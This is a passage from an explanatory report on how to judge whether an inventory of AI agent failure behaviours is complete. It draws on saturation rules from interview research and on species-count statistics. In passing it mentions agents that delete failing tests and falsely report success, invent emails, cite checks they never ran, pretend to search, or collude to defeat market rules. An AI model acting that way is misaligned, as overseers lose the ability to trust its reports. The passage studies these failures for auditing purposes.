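A tougher test is whether AutoTraceGT finds the failures that human experts found in the same transcripts. Experts had already listed the failures in transcripts from three sets of agent tasks. Lu and colleagues ran the program on those transcripts and had GPT-5 judge which of its categories matched the experts' categories. Roughly, two categories matched if a fix for one would also fix the other. For comparison, they had a model build a list in a single pass over as many transcripts as it could take in.

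| Tasks | Categories in human list | Categories from AutoTraceGT | Human list covered by AutoTraceGT | Human list covered by single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 63.6% |

The coverage figures don't correspond to whole numbers of human categories, although they read most naturally as shares of those categories. For example, 75.0% of 15 categories would be 11.25, and 90.9% of 10 would be 9.09. The reverse measure, the share of AutoTraceGT's list that has a match in the human one, doesn't fit the category counts either. The reported values are 60%, 63% and 89%, but the numbers of unmatched categories imply 65%, 53% and 85%. Lu and colleagues define these measures only in words, so 75.0% and 90.9% are best read as "about three quarters"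 and "about nine tenths".

The judge may also have been too strict. Two graduate students labelled 100 of the pairs and agreed on 87, for a kappa of 0.74. Their kappas with the judge were 0.66 and 0.76. Among the 87 pairs they agreed on, they overturned seven of the judge's "no match" verdicts and only one "match", which suggests the true coverage is somewhat higher.

AutoTraceGT also found 17 categories with no match in the human lists. The same two students reviewed them, accepted all 17 as real behaviours and agreed that 14 were failures. In one, an agent announces a change of plan and then carries on as before. In another, it takes no action when the task requires one. Because the judge was strict, a few of the 17 may be human categories under other names, but probably not most.

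Two careful analyses of the same transcripts each missed things that the other found. ALFWorld is the strongest example because it has 100 transcripts and, in a separate test, all six runs on it met the stopping rule. GAIA and WebShop have only 50 transcripts each, fewer than two full batches of 30, so it's doubtful that their lists saturated in the same sense. GAIA also had the weakest coverage. For 42% of its transcripts, no AutoTraceGT category covered the reason that the human experts had given for the failure.

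Lu and colleagues say their stopping rule isn't the same as saturation as qualitative researchers understand it, and suggest that a better rule would also count the examples in each category. They warn that because a language model does all the coding, the codebooks can inherit its blind spots, including any that leading models share. A language model also judged the matches. The tests covered only single agents working in English on public benchmarks. Lu and colleagues advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

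A change of setting can also reveal gaps in a list. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. They coded until saturation and ended with 20 kinds of failure, seven of which have no counterpart in MAST. In one of the seven, agents collude to defeat the rules of a market. In another, an agent reports that a document is unavailable without asking the colleague who has it. Three of the MAST failures, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. Neither list is wrong, but an auditor who used MAST in this new setting would have had no category for collusion.

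Shekkizhar and colleagues describe their list as stable for the runs they studied but not exhaustive. They checked claims such as "the document was not provided" against logs of what each agent could access, because a reader can't tell from the agents' messages alone whether such claims are true.

### Auditing tools that start with a list

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an auditor model to put the model under test into simulated situations and a judge model to score the resulting conversations. It does not build its list of behaviours from transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

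The search depends on two lists that people write beforehand. One contains "seeds", short descriptions of situations for the auditor model to act out. The other contains the behaviours that the judge scores. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), ideas for seeds come from brainstorming, real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, and outsiders can contribute their own. The developers drop ideas that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to be informative, and try the rest on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. This finds working seeds efficiently, but it probably favours behaviours that models have already shown.

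The 2.0 release added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Anthropic argues that a larger and more varied library improves the odds of finding unseen failures. This is surely right, but Anthropic gives no rule for when the library is large enough. An audit ends when the seeds run out. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current documentation, describes a full audit as more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each, which typically takes a few hours. Users can also pick a subset or write their own seeds.

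The judge scores 38 built-in dimensions, one of which covers anything "concretely concerning or dangerous", so it can flag a behaviour that nobody listed. It produces only a score and a written justification, which a person still has to read to name and define the behaviour. The scores aren't rates of misbehaviour. Anthropic cautions that their absolute values depend on how many seeds could prompt each behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

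Auditors can use a companion tool, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, to test in more depth behaviours they can already name. The user describes a behaviour, such as validating someone's fantastical beliefs, and the program generates test situations and a scoring guide for it. It also has more than 20 built-in behaviours. The tool can show which situations a known behaviour appears in, but it isn't designed to find unknown ones.

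*Distill to Detect* (2026) found a preset list too limited when it used Petri to look for hidden preferences in models. It concluded that the standard version would under-report them, because its seeds don't probe for odd preferences and its judge doesn't score them. The paper replaced both, using five seeds of its own and running each six times. Writing those seeds was possible because the kind of behaviour to look for was already known.

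## Applying a saturation rule, and what tests of such rules found

Interview researchers had to decide when to stop long before anyone audited a language model. They have written step-by-step rules for stopping once nothing new turns up, and have tested such rules on finished studies to see how much an analyst following them would have missed.

### How saturation became a reason to stop

Glaser and Strauss used the word "saturation" more narrowly than most people do now. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) quotes their 1967 definition, under which a category is saturated when no further data help the researcher develop its properties. The researcher was also meant to seek out groups that would make the data as diverse as possible. Saturation therefore depended on how well the researcher understood one category after looking hard for exceptions, and had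 little to do with the length of a list.

Later researchers applied the word "saturation" to whole studies. Saunders and colleagues distinguish four uses: the development of a theory's categories, the appearance of new codes, the number of examples for codes chosen in advance, and repetition in what people say. Auditors who call a behaviour inventory saturated usually mean that new codes have stopped appearing. Saunders and colleagues point out that this is a prediction about unseen data, and that a researcher can check it only by continuing past the chosen stopping point. One team they cite declared saturation after ten interviews, then held two more to confirm it.

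Despite these doubts, saturation is a standard way to defend a sample size. Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, reviewed 214 studies from three health journals. Researchers often gave no reason for their sample size, and those who did mostly cited saturation or practical limits. Francis, Johnston and colleagues (2010), in *What is an adequate sample size?*, looked at 18 papers that mentioned data saturation. In 15 of them, researchers claimed to have reached it, but it wasn't clear how they had decided. According to research that Saunders and colleagues cite, sample sizes in interview studies are also commonly multiples of ten, which would be unlikely if researchers really stopped when they ran out of new material.

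### Two rules written as procedures

Francis and colleagues wanted a rule that readers could check. Theirs has three steps:

1. Before starting, choose the size of an initial sample that covers the kinds of people who matter to the study. They used 10.
2. Also choose how many further interviews in a row must add nothing new. They used 3.
3. After the initial sample, check after every interview, and stop once the last three have added nothing. The first check covers interviews 11 to 13, the next covers 12 to 14, and so on.

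They tried the rule on two studies. In one, a team interviewed 14 family doctors about treating sore throats without antibiotics and felt it had reached saturation. But interview 13 had produced two new beliefs, so the rule would have required at least two more interviews. In the other, a team asked relatives of people with Paget's disease, a bone disorder, about taking a genetic test. Interview 14 still produced new beliefs, but interviews 15 to 17 produced none, and the team stopped there with 35 beliefs.

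In the second study, interviews 11 to 13 produced no new beliefs about what would make the test easier or harder to take, but interview 14 produced one, so a team interested only in that topic would have stopped too early. Francis and colleagues consider it acceptable to miss one belief in 35 and compare their rule to the 5% significance level in statistics. That comparison is generous to the rule, because a significance level limits how often an error can happen, while one belief in 35 is the result of a single study.

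Their rule also counts only beliefs that at least two people mentioned. They were preparing a questionnaire for a whole population, so a belief that only one person held was no use to them. The relatives expressed 44 beliefs in total, so nine never counted. An auditor who copied this would discard every behaviour seen only once before applying the rule. It would also make the last interviews appear to add fewer new beliefs than they did. If a belief counts from its first mention, as it seems to in their graphs, nothing first mentioned in the last interview can count, because no later interview could repeat it.

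Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, replaced the all-or-nothing test with a ratio. The analyst chooses three numbers:

- The base size is the number of interviews at the start whose themes form the denominator.
- The run length is the number of consecutive interviews in which the analyst counts new themes, which form the numerator.
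- The new-information threshold is the ratio at or below which the analyst stops.

In their invented example, the base size is 4 interviews, the run length is 2 interviews and the threshold is 5%. The first four interviews add 17, 8, 5 and 7 themes, so the base is 37 themes. Each run starts one interview after the previous run started.

| Interviews in the run | New themes | Share of the 37 base themes | Decision |
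|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 19% | continue |
| 6 and 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 11% | continue |
| 7 and 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3% | stop |

The analyst reports saturation at "6+2" interviews, meaning that six were enough and two more confirmed it.

In Guest and colleagues' example, the analyst who stopped after eight interviews had 45 themes and lacked at least six that another twelve interviews would have provided. Guest and colleagues say that with a threshold of zero, the analyst would have stopped at 10+2. Interviews 9 and 10 must therefore each have contained at least one new theme, since otherwise the stricter rule would have ended the study sooner. Two new themes are 5.4% of 37, so the ratio went back above 5% almost as soon as the analyst stopped. Interviews 13 to 20 added four more themes.

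Guest and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know what the next five interviews would have added without doing them, and that the choice of threshold is subjective. Using a ratio can only partly cancel out differences in how finely analysts divide their codes. Guest and colleagues argue that it cancels them because finer codes increase both the numerator and the denominator. But with codes as fine as the narrowest grouping that Spangher and colleagues tried, every run of two interviews would add about half as many new codes as the base of four interviews, and the ratio would stay near 50% however many interviews followed.

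### How much the rules missed in finished studies

To test their rule, Guest and colleagues took three finished interview studies and used a computer to create 10,000 artificial versions of each. Each version was a random sequence of interviews from the original study, in which the same interview could appear more than once. They applied the rule to each version and measured the share of the original study's codes that the analyst would have found by the stopping point. The table gives the range of median results across several base sizes and run lengths, leaving out the two or three confirming interviews at the end.

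| Study | Interviews | Codes | Interviews needed, 5% threshold | Codes found | Interviews needed, 0% threshold | Codes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American men on seeking health care | 40 | 93 | 6–7 | 78–83% | 11–14 | 87–90% |
| Mothers on medical risk and research in pregnancy | 48 | 85 | 6–8 | 79–82% | 11–14 | 87–89% |
| Women at higher risk of HIV in Kenya and South Africa | 60 | 55 | 8–12 | 62–71% | 12–16 | 69–76% |

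The base size made almost no difference. Requiring no new codes raised the share of codes found by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, but required up to twice as many interviews. The rule did worst on the study with the most varied participants, where an analyst using the 5% threshold would typically have missed about a third of the codes.

These figures are medians, and an auditor's single attempt could do much worse. In the HIV study, with a run length of two, the worst 5% of versions stopped with at most 49% of the codes, even when the threshold was zero. The denominator includes only codes found in the original 40 to 60 interviews, which pushes the percentages up. But a repeated interview can't add anything new, so the artificial studies probably stopped a little sooner than real ones would.

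Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017), in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, asked whether finding a code is the same as understanding it. They reanalysed 25 interviews with HIV patients of a veterans' clinic in Atlanta and recorded when each of the study's 45 codes first appeared. In the first interview, 53% of the codes appeared, and 91% had appeared by the ninth. By then the analysts had also made 92% of their changes to the code definitions. Hennink and colleagues therefore put code saturation at nine interviews, although they chose that point after seeing the results. Four new codes appeared in the remaining 16 interviews, and these were more abstract than the early ones, such as "systemic apathy" and "not a death sentence".

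They then followed nine codes through all 25 interviews, noting each new aspect that a patient mentioned. They called the point where new aspects stopped appearing "meaning saturation". Concrete codes reached it quickly. "Feel well" took four interviews, and "time", which covered travel and waiting, took nine. Abstract codes took longer. "Not a death sentence" needed 16 interviews, "disclosure" 17 and "HIV stigma" 24, while "responsibility for health" was still gaining new aspects in the last interview. Codes that came up often didn't reach saturation any sooner than rare ones.

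An audit has the same problem with broad behaviours. Suppose auditors add "false report of success" to the inventory because an agent deleted a failing test. The behaviour is now listed, but they may need many more transcripts to learn that the same agent also invents emails, cites checks it never ran and reports on files it never opened. Someone who writes a grader after the first example will probably make it check only for deleted tests.

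The small numbers in these studies are fairly typical. In a 2022 review, *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, Hennink and Kaiser found 23 articles that had assessed saturation, 17 with real data and 6 with statistical models. Those with real data reached it within 9 to 17 interviews. But most had similar participants and narrow questions, and most looked only at whether codes had appeared. The exceptions, such as studies in several countries, needed larger samples. In *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (2024), Wutich, Beresford and Bernard suggest 9 interviews for themes and 24 for meaning, close to what Hennink and colleagues found in the one clinic.

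Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, re-examined five larger studies of patients and doctors for the US Food and Drug Administration, with 30 to 70 interviews each. Analysts had used 90% of the codes after 15 to 23 interviews, but they first applied some codes in the final interview of one study and within the last four interviews of the others. In the largest study, they reached 90% at interview 23 and used the last new code at interview 67 of 70.

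The late finish is partly a result of the measure. The total is whatever the study had found when it ended, so a study with many rare codes will nearly always reach 100% close to its last interview, however long it runs. The late finish is still good evidence that there were more codes to find. Between 44% and 64% of the late codes applied to only one interview. Most had been in the codebook from the beginning, before anyone mentioned them, but in most of the studies analysts had to add between 18% and 27% of the late codes. In a study that combined two very different medical conditions, they had to add 69%.

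Squire and colleagues also found that studies with more structured questions, and with codes chosen mostly in advance, saturated sooner. Surprisingly, when they counted only the top-level codes, it took three or four more interviews to reach 90%. Auditors therefore can't assume that coarser categories will saturate faster, although they usually do.

Interviews can also reach saturation because each person gave only a few answers. In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (2018), Weller, Vickers and colleagues used 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits, scary things or what mothers do. They defined saturation as the point where they expected one more person to add less than one new item. The median set needed 75 people, and the range was 15 to 194. When they cut every list to its first three answers, the median fell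 to 16. But the cut lists left out many items. Twenty people's full lists of scary things contained 153 different items, and their cut lists contained 34.

Analysts who note only the first failure in each transcript, as Husain and Shankar suggest for beginners, limit what they record in the same way, so they can expect to reach saturation sooner for the same bad reason.

Weller and colleagues concluded that researchers should aim to find the most salient items rather than every item. Small samples do this well. In 26 of the 28 sets, the first ten full lists captured at least 95% of the items that a fifth or more of people mentioned. This result is reassuring for a researcher studying a community's common views, but it is of very little use to an auditor worried about a rare severe behaviour.

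### What a quiet run proves

The tests above compare a rule with an available larger sample. Auditors who have only their own transcripts can use probability to work out what they can conclude from a quiet run, which is a series of transcripts with no new behaviour.

Let u be the share of transcripts that show some behaviour not on the list. If auditors draw k transcripts at random and independently, each has a 1 − u chance of showing no unlisted behaviour, so the chance that none does is (1 − u)^k.

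If 5% of transcripts show a behaviour missing from the list (u = 5%), a team would still see 20 transcripts in a row with nothing new about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

Auditors can also use the formula in reverse. Given a quiet run of length k, they can solve for the value of u at which a run that long would occur only 5% of the time. This value is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k once k is above about 20. Larger values of u are hard to reconcile with the run they saw.

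| Quiet transcripts in a row | Chance of this if u is 5% | Highest u not excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 12 | 54% | 22% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 36 | 16% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 299 | under 0.001% | 1% |

The first row is the stopping criterion of Francis and colleagues, which researchers still use. In *Dialoguing with algorithms*, a study of how older adults use AI for health decisions, the team stopped after 16 interviews because the last three had added nothing new. On their own, three such interviews can't rule out that most further interviews would add something. Researchers who use such a rule are really relying on the shape of the whole curve and experience with similar studies.

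*Dynamic resilience and adaptation among Chinese military veterans* used a cleaner test, building its codebook from 25 interviews and then coding 12 others that had been held aside. None of the 12 required a new concept. With a sample that small, 22% of interviews could still contain something new, even if the 12 had been drawn at random. For the OPPO team's 36 agent records, described earlier, the corresponding figure is 8%.

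To rule out with 95% confidence that 1% of transcripts contain an unlisted behaviour, auditors need 299 transcripts in which coders find none. To rule out 0.1%, they need 2,995. Both figures assume that coders notice every unlisted behaviour. If coders notice only half, auditors need 598 transcripts instead of 299.

The constructed audit shows that a short run of transcripts with no new category is weak evidence that a list is complete. If the auditors had read their 400 transcripts in random order, the last 20 would have contained no new category about 53% of the time, even though 12 of the 40 categories had turned up only once. Whether the auditors could have reported that nothing new was appearing would have depended largely on the order in which they read the transcripts.

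### Checking until a quiet run appears

The calculation applies to a run that the auditors chose in advance, such as the next 20 transcripts after they froze the list. Most saturation rules don't fix the run in advance. Francis and colleagues, for example, check after every interview and stop at the first run with nothing new, which gives such a run many more opportunities to occur by chance.

In the artificial case that Li and colleagues used, 5% of sessions show a new kind of failure, however many have already been read. A team that reads one run of 20 transcripts has a 36% chance of finding no new kind. If the team instead checks after each transcript and stops once 20 in a row show nothing new, it has a 72% chance of stopping within 40 transcripts and about a 98% chance within 100. On average, it will stop after 36 transcripts with a list as incomplete as when it started, because 5% of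 further sessions will still show a new kind of failure.

Short runs of interviews with nothing new are weaker evidence of saturation. Interviewers who kept learning something new from half of their interviews indefinitely would still get three in a row with nothing new after an average of 14 interviews.

In practice, u usually falls as the team reads, because each behaviour it finds goes on the list. The artificial case is therefore too pessimistic for common behaviours. It is about right when u is made up of many rare behaviours, because listing one of them barely lowers u. In the shop chatbot example, finding one of the 20 rare behaviours would lower u only from 1% to 0.95%.

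The fresh batch of transcripts that auditors code after freezing the codebook can solve this problem too, if they draw it at random and fix its size in advance. They can use any stopping rule for the earlier search, then report how many transcripts in the fresh batch show an unlisted behaviour. If none of 299 do, the 1% limit holds.

If a new behaviour does turn up, they should add it to the list and report that the test failed. They can't keep drawing sets of 299 transcripts until one shows nothing new, because that is the same repeated checking with longer runs. But they can plan for a second attempt from the start. If they allow each attempt a 2.5% chance of a false pass instead of 5%, each one needs 368 transcripts, and the overall confidence stays at 95%.

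### Whether there is a fixed set of categories to find

The discussion so far has assumed that unlisted behaviours are already in the transcripts and can be found by reading more of them. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject that assumption for much of qualitative research. In their method, reflexive thematic analysis, codes change throughout the work as the analyst's understanding deepens.

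They argue that relying on saturation means treating the analyst as an archaeologist who digs meaning out of the data until none is left. In their view, meaning comes from an analyst interpreting a passage with a particular question and background, so another reading can always produce something new. An analyst who stops finding themes has therefore decided to stop rather than exhausted the data.

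Braun and Clarke also offer an explanation for the small numbers in saturation tests. The example codes in those studies are mostly broad labels for things people said outright, such as "cleanliness of facilities". Researchers often take their themes from the interview questions and ask everyone the same questions, which Braun and Clarke say makes saturation "virtually inevitable". Squire and colleagues' finding that structured questions and preset codes saturate sooner fits this explanation well.

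However, Braun and Clarke accept that saturation is coherent for research in which several coders apply a fixed codebook and measure their agreement. A behaviour inventory has to be made this way. A developer who wants to know whether false reports of finished work rose between two versions of a model needs to use the same definition for both, and graders can't apply a category that depends on one analyst's interpretation. Many of the behaviours, such as deleting a test file, can also be checked in a log, whereas people can disagree about the attitudes that interviewers study, such as whether a patient accepts a diagnosis.

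This reply justifies counting categories, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. When GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator, the log would have shown a tool call and a correct sum. A reader could label hundreds of such transcripts "uses browser" and truthfully report that nothing new was appearing. The behaviour becomes a category when someone asks whether the model was pretending to search, and reading more transcripts with the old question in mind may never lead anyone to ask that.

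Saunders and colleagues argue that saturation can't be evidence that coding decisions were good, because it follows directly from those decisions.

Auditors should therefore report, along with the list, the questions their coders asked when reading the transcripts. They can also test the list by rereading some old transcripts with a different question, such as what the user would wrongly believe at the end of the conversation. If that produces new categories, the coders had stopped finding new ones earlier because of what they were looking for.

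### What carries over to model transcripts

The general pattern of these results should carry over to AI behaviours, because it doesn't depend on the data being interviews. Common categories appear early, then the rate of new ones drops steeply, leaving a long tail of rare categories, many seen only once. Saturation takes longer when the material is more varied and comes too soon when the notes are thin. AutoTraceGT's lists, which were saturated but incomplete, also fit this pattern.

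Sample sizes from interview research don't carry over to transcripts of an AI model. An auditor who cites that research to justify reading 12 or 17 transcripts makes a mistake already common within interview research. Braun and Clarke describe a team that used the figure of 12 interviews to justify a sample of 12 videos. Another team cited Braun and Clarke as recommending at least 12 interviews, but Braun and Clarke say they never did.

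One reason is that model failures can be much rarer than the codes in the study by Hennink and colleagues, where the average code appeared in 14.5 of the 25 interviews, or 58%. False reports of finished work, a common failure by the standards of OpenAI's list, appeared in about 0.26% of GPT-5.4's replies. An auditor would have to read about 1,150 random replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. For Calculator Hacking, at 35 per 100,000, the auditor would have to read about 8,600.

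Interviews also contain much more to code than transcripts do. An interviewer spends an hour asking each person about the same subject and can follow up on vague answers, so the first patient in Atlanta supplied 24 codes. A transcript covers whatever the user wanted and may show only one behaviour worth labelling.

This can make a rule useless, because the same transcripts can lead to opposite decisions. In the constructed audit, each transcript has one label. If the auditors treated each transcript as one interview, the base of four would contain at most four categories, and a single new one would be at least 25% of the base. Under the 5% rule of Guest and colleagues, they would stop as soon as two transcripts in a row added no new category, probably within the first few dozen. If they instead treated each batch of 50 transcripts as one interview, the base would be 200 transcripts with about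 33 categories. Each later run of 100 would add three or four new categories on average, so the ratio would still be around 10%, above the threshold, when they reached the end of the 400.

Interviewers usually choose participants for what they can contribute, and Guest and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method doesn't need a random sample. But without random sampling, nobody can calculate a limit on u from a run that turns up nothing new. Auditors with access to logs have an advantage here because they can sample at random, as long as they don't use the deliberately varied transcripts from the search as their test set.

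They can also use bigger samples. Francis and colleagues warn that holding more interviews than necessary wastes participants' time, which is a serious objection to 299 interviews but hardly applies to 299 existing transcripts. At the four hours per case that Liu and colleagues' annotators needed, though, reading 299 transcripts would take about 1,200 hours. A program can code that many for a few dollars, but the 1% limit then covers only behaviours the program would flag as new.

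## Estimating what is unlisted from how often each behaviour was seen

A quiet run covers only the end of a sample. Auditors can learn more by counting how often each behaviour occurred in the whole sample, because the numbers of behaviours seen exactly once (singletons) and exactly twice (doubletons) help them estimate how much the sample missed.

*Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 1943 study of Malayan butterflies and to wartime code-breaking work at Bletchley Park by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

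### The chance that the next transcript shows something new

Suppose the auditors in the constructed audit had set aside one of their 400 transcripts at random and built the list from the other 399. The behaviour in that transcript would be missing from the list only if it was one of the 12 singletons, which each occurred in a single transcript. The chance of this is 12 in 400, or 3%. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, f1/n, where f1 is the number of singletons and n is the number of transcripts.

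Algebra gives the same result. A behaviour with probability p appears in exactly one of n independent transcripts with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), because it could appear in any of the n and must be absent from the other n − 1. Summing this over all behaviours, listed or not, gives the expected number of singletons. Dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Each term is a behaviour's probability multiplied by the chance that it is absent from n − 1 transcripts, so the sum is the expected missing mass after n − 1 transcripts.

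The auditors have read one transcript more than that, and it can only have lowered the missing mass. So on average f1/n is too high, by at most 1/n, which is 0.25 percentage points here. The derivation does not depend on how many behaviours exist or how common they are.

Han and colleagues prove that Good–Turing methods are not the best way to estimate the probability of every category at once. This result doesn't count against using f1/n in an audit, because f1/n estimates only the total probability of the unseen categories.

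### The number of missing categories

Auditors can estimate how many categories are missing with the Chao1 formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao. The estimate is f1² / (2 × f2), where f1 is the number of categories seen exactly once and f2 is the number seen exactly twice.

The formula is easiest to understand if all the rare categories are equally common, so that each occurs λ times on average in a sample of this size. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual law for rare events, the numbers of these categories seen zero times, once and twice are then in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice gives the number never seen, whatever λ is.

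In the constructed audit this gives 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 missing categories. (The exact version multiplies by (n − 1)/n, which changes 12 to 11.97.) The auditors have listed 40 of an estimated 52 categories, so their list is about 77% complete by count, although it is about 97% complete by probability.

Real categories aren't equally common, so the formula underestimates the number of unseen categories on average. The rarest categories make up most of the unseen ones, but they supply few singletons and almost no doubletons, so they barely affect the estimate. In general, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the expected f1 is at most 2n/(n − 1) times the expected f2 times the expected number of unseen categories, with equality only if all categories are equally likely.

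Two invented models show how far below the truth the estimate can be. They differ only in their rare behaviours. The table gives the averages to expect from 400 random transcripts.

| Rare behaviours in the model | Singletons | Doubletons | Missing mass | Missing categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33, each in 1 transcript in 400 | 12 | 6 | 3% | 12 |
| 22, each in 1 in 200, and 610, each in 1 in 40,000 | 12 | 6 | 3% | about 607 |

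The auditors can't tell from f1 and f2 which of these models they have. Good–Turing is right for both, while Chao1 is right for the first and undercounts the second by about 595 categories. The second model could have thousands more behaviours, each rarer still, without visibly changing the sample. So no sample can put an upper limit on the number of missing categories, and auditors should report "at least about 12 missing" and "at most about 77% complete by count".

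If the auditors kept reading, the two models would still look alike for a while. Another 400 transcripts would add about 8 new categories in the first model and 9 in the second. After another 40,000, the totals would be 12 and about 385. This fits ecologists' rule of thumb against forecasting beyond a doubling of the sample.

### When one transcript shows several behaviours

In the calculations so far, each transcript has one label. Agent transcripts often need more than one, since an agent can misread a file, edit the wrong file and then falsely claim to have run the tests.

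The Chao2 formula deals with this by counting transcripts instead of labels. Its singletons are the categories that occur in exactly one transcript, however many times they occur there, and its doubletons are those that occur in exactly two. The arithmetic is otherwise the same. Counting passages instead would make the list look more complete than it is. For example, if one agent deletes five tests in a single task and no other agent deletes any, the behaviour has occurred in only one transcript, but counting passages would remove it from the singletons.

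Suppose the coders return to the 400 transcripts and label every behaviour, not just the main one. They apply 1,000 labels, and the list grows to 60 categories, of which 20 occur in one transcript and 10 in two. Chao2 gives 20² / (2 × 10) = 20 missing categories, so the list contains at most about 75% of the categories.

The missing mass can now mean several things. The 20 singletons are 2% of all labels, so about one in 50 further labels would be for an unlisted behaviour. They also equal 5% of the number of transcripts, so 100 further transcripts should contain about five instances of unlisted behaviours. But some transcripts contain more than one singleton. If the 20 singletons come from 16 transcripts, the same argument about setting one transcript aside gives a chance of about 16 in 400, or 4%, that the next transcript shows any unlisted behaviour. Most auditors will want this last figure,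 but they should state what any figure they report is a percentage of.

### How uncertain the estimates are

A different sample of 400 transcripts would have given a different number of singletons. A standard approximation puts the typical error of f1/n at √(f1 + 2 × f2) / n, which is √24 / 400, or 1.2 percentage points, so the audit is compatible with a missing mass of about 0.6% to 5.4%.

A guarantee that holds for every possible set of behaviours is much wider. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote one that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved in 2003. They need it because they link a model's false statements to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data, which is the same kind of count. With probability at least 1 − γ, the missing mass differs from f1/n by no more than

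1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05. With 400 transcripts the margin is 25.6 percentage points, so the auditors can guarantee only that the missing mass is below about 29%. With 100,000 transcripts the margin falls to 1.6 points. They would need roughly 257,000 transcripts to bring it down to one point.

The margin is wide partly because the proof adds the worst-case deviation of the missing mass from its average to the worst-case deviation of f1/n from its own. The second allows for a single transcript changing f1 by as much as 2. The 29% is an upper limit that assumes nothing about the behaviours, not a likely value. It also requires a sample size chosen in advance, so auditors who recompute f1/n after every batch and stop when they like the answer have the same problem as those who wait for a quiet run.

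The estimated number of missing categories is even more sensitive to chance. If one of the 12 singletons had appeared in one more conversation, the audit would have had 11 singletons and 7 doubletons, and Chao1 would have given an estimate of 8.6 missing categories. If one of the doubletons had instead appeared in one fewer conversation, the estimate would have been 16.9, nearly twice as high.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) studies this fragility in small samples. In its worked example, a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, of which three occur once, two occur twice and one occurs eight times. Good–Turing gives a missing mass of 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% in the population that the paper assumes. That 21% is made up of 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 1% each,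 but the Chao formula estimates only 2.25 unseen meanings. The 15 answers therefore gave a good estimate of how often a new meaning would appear, but a very poor one of how many meanings were unseen.

Their remedy pulls the missing-mass estimate towards 50% when singletons make up a large share of the sample. In tests on artificial populations, it estimated missing mass about as well as plain Good–Turing and better than several other methods. With the settings they used, it would raise the estimate in the constructed audit from 3% to about 3.1%. This is a little more cautious, but the remedy can't supply the information a larger sample would.

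### Why no formula works for every model

The guarantee in the last section limits the error in percentage points, and that error shrinks as the sample grows. This may not be enough for a very reliable system, because an auditor may need to know whether the missing mass is one or two in 100 million, and both round to zero percent.

Elchanan Mossel and Mesrob Ohannessian proved in 2019 that no method can learn the missing mass in this relative sense for every distribution, however large the sample, unless it assumes something about the rare categories (cited in Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026, *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*).

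A simplified version of the argument uses a model with one common behaviour and a series of rare ones, with probabilities of roughly 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 million, 1 in a trillion and so on. Before the audit, someone tosses a coin for each rare behaviour and doubles its probability if the coin lands heads.

After a million transcripts, the first rare behaviour has occurred about 100 or 200 times, so the auditors can tell how its coin landed. The second has almost certainly not occurred. No behaviour has occurred exactly once, so Good–Turing estimates the missing mass as zero. The true value is almost exactly 1 or 2 in 100 million, depending on the second behaviour's coin toss, which didn't affect anything the auditors saw. If they guess 1.4 in 100 million, they will be wrong by about 40% if the true value is 1 in 100 million and about 30% if it is 2.

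Ten billion transcripts would show how that coin toss came out, but the auditors would then have the same trouble with the third behaviour, and so on at every larger scale. For any method they use, there is some series of coin tosses for which the relative error does not approach zero as they collect more transcripts.

Auditors can estimate how many behaviours are unlisted by assuming that rare behaviours follow a regular pattern. In *NOVA*, an analysis of AI systems that search for new knowledge, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) assume that the probability of finding each thing falls as a power of its rank, a pattern known as a Zipf tail. The amount of searching needed to find D different things then grows as D^α, where α measures how steeply the probabilities fall. If α is 2, doubling the length of a list takes four times as much searching. A Zipf tail may be a reasonable assumption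 for an audit, but auditors can check it only against the behaviours they have seen, and it could easily fail for the rest.

### Software testing as a search for species

Software testers had the same problem before auditors of AI models did. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test as an animal caught in a trap. Böhme applied the idea to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to try to make it crash. A species can be, for example, a path, which is a specific sequence of steps through the program's code.

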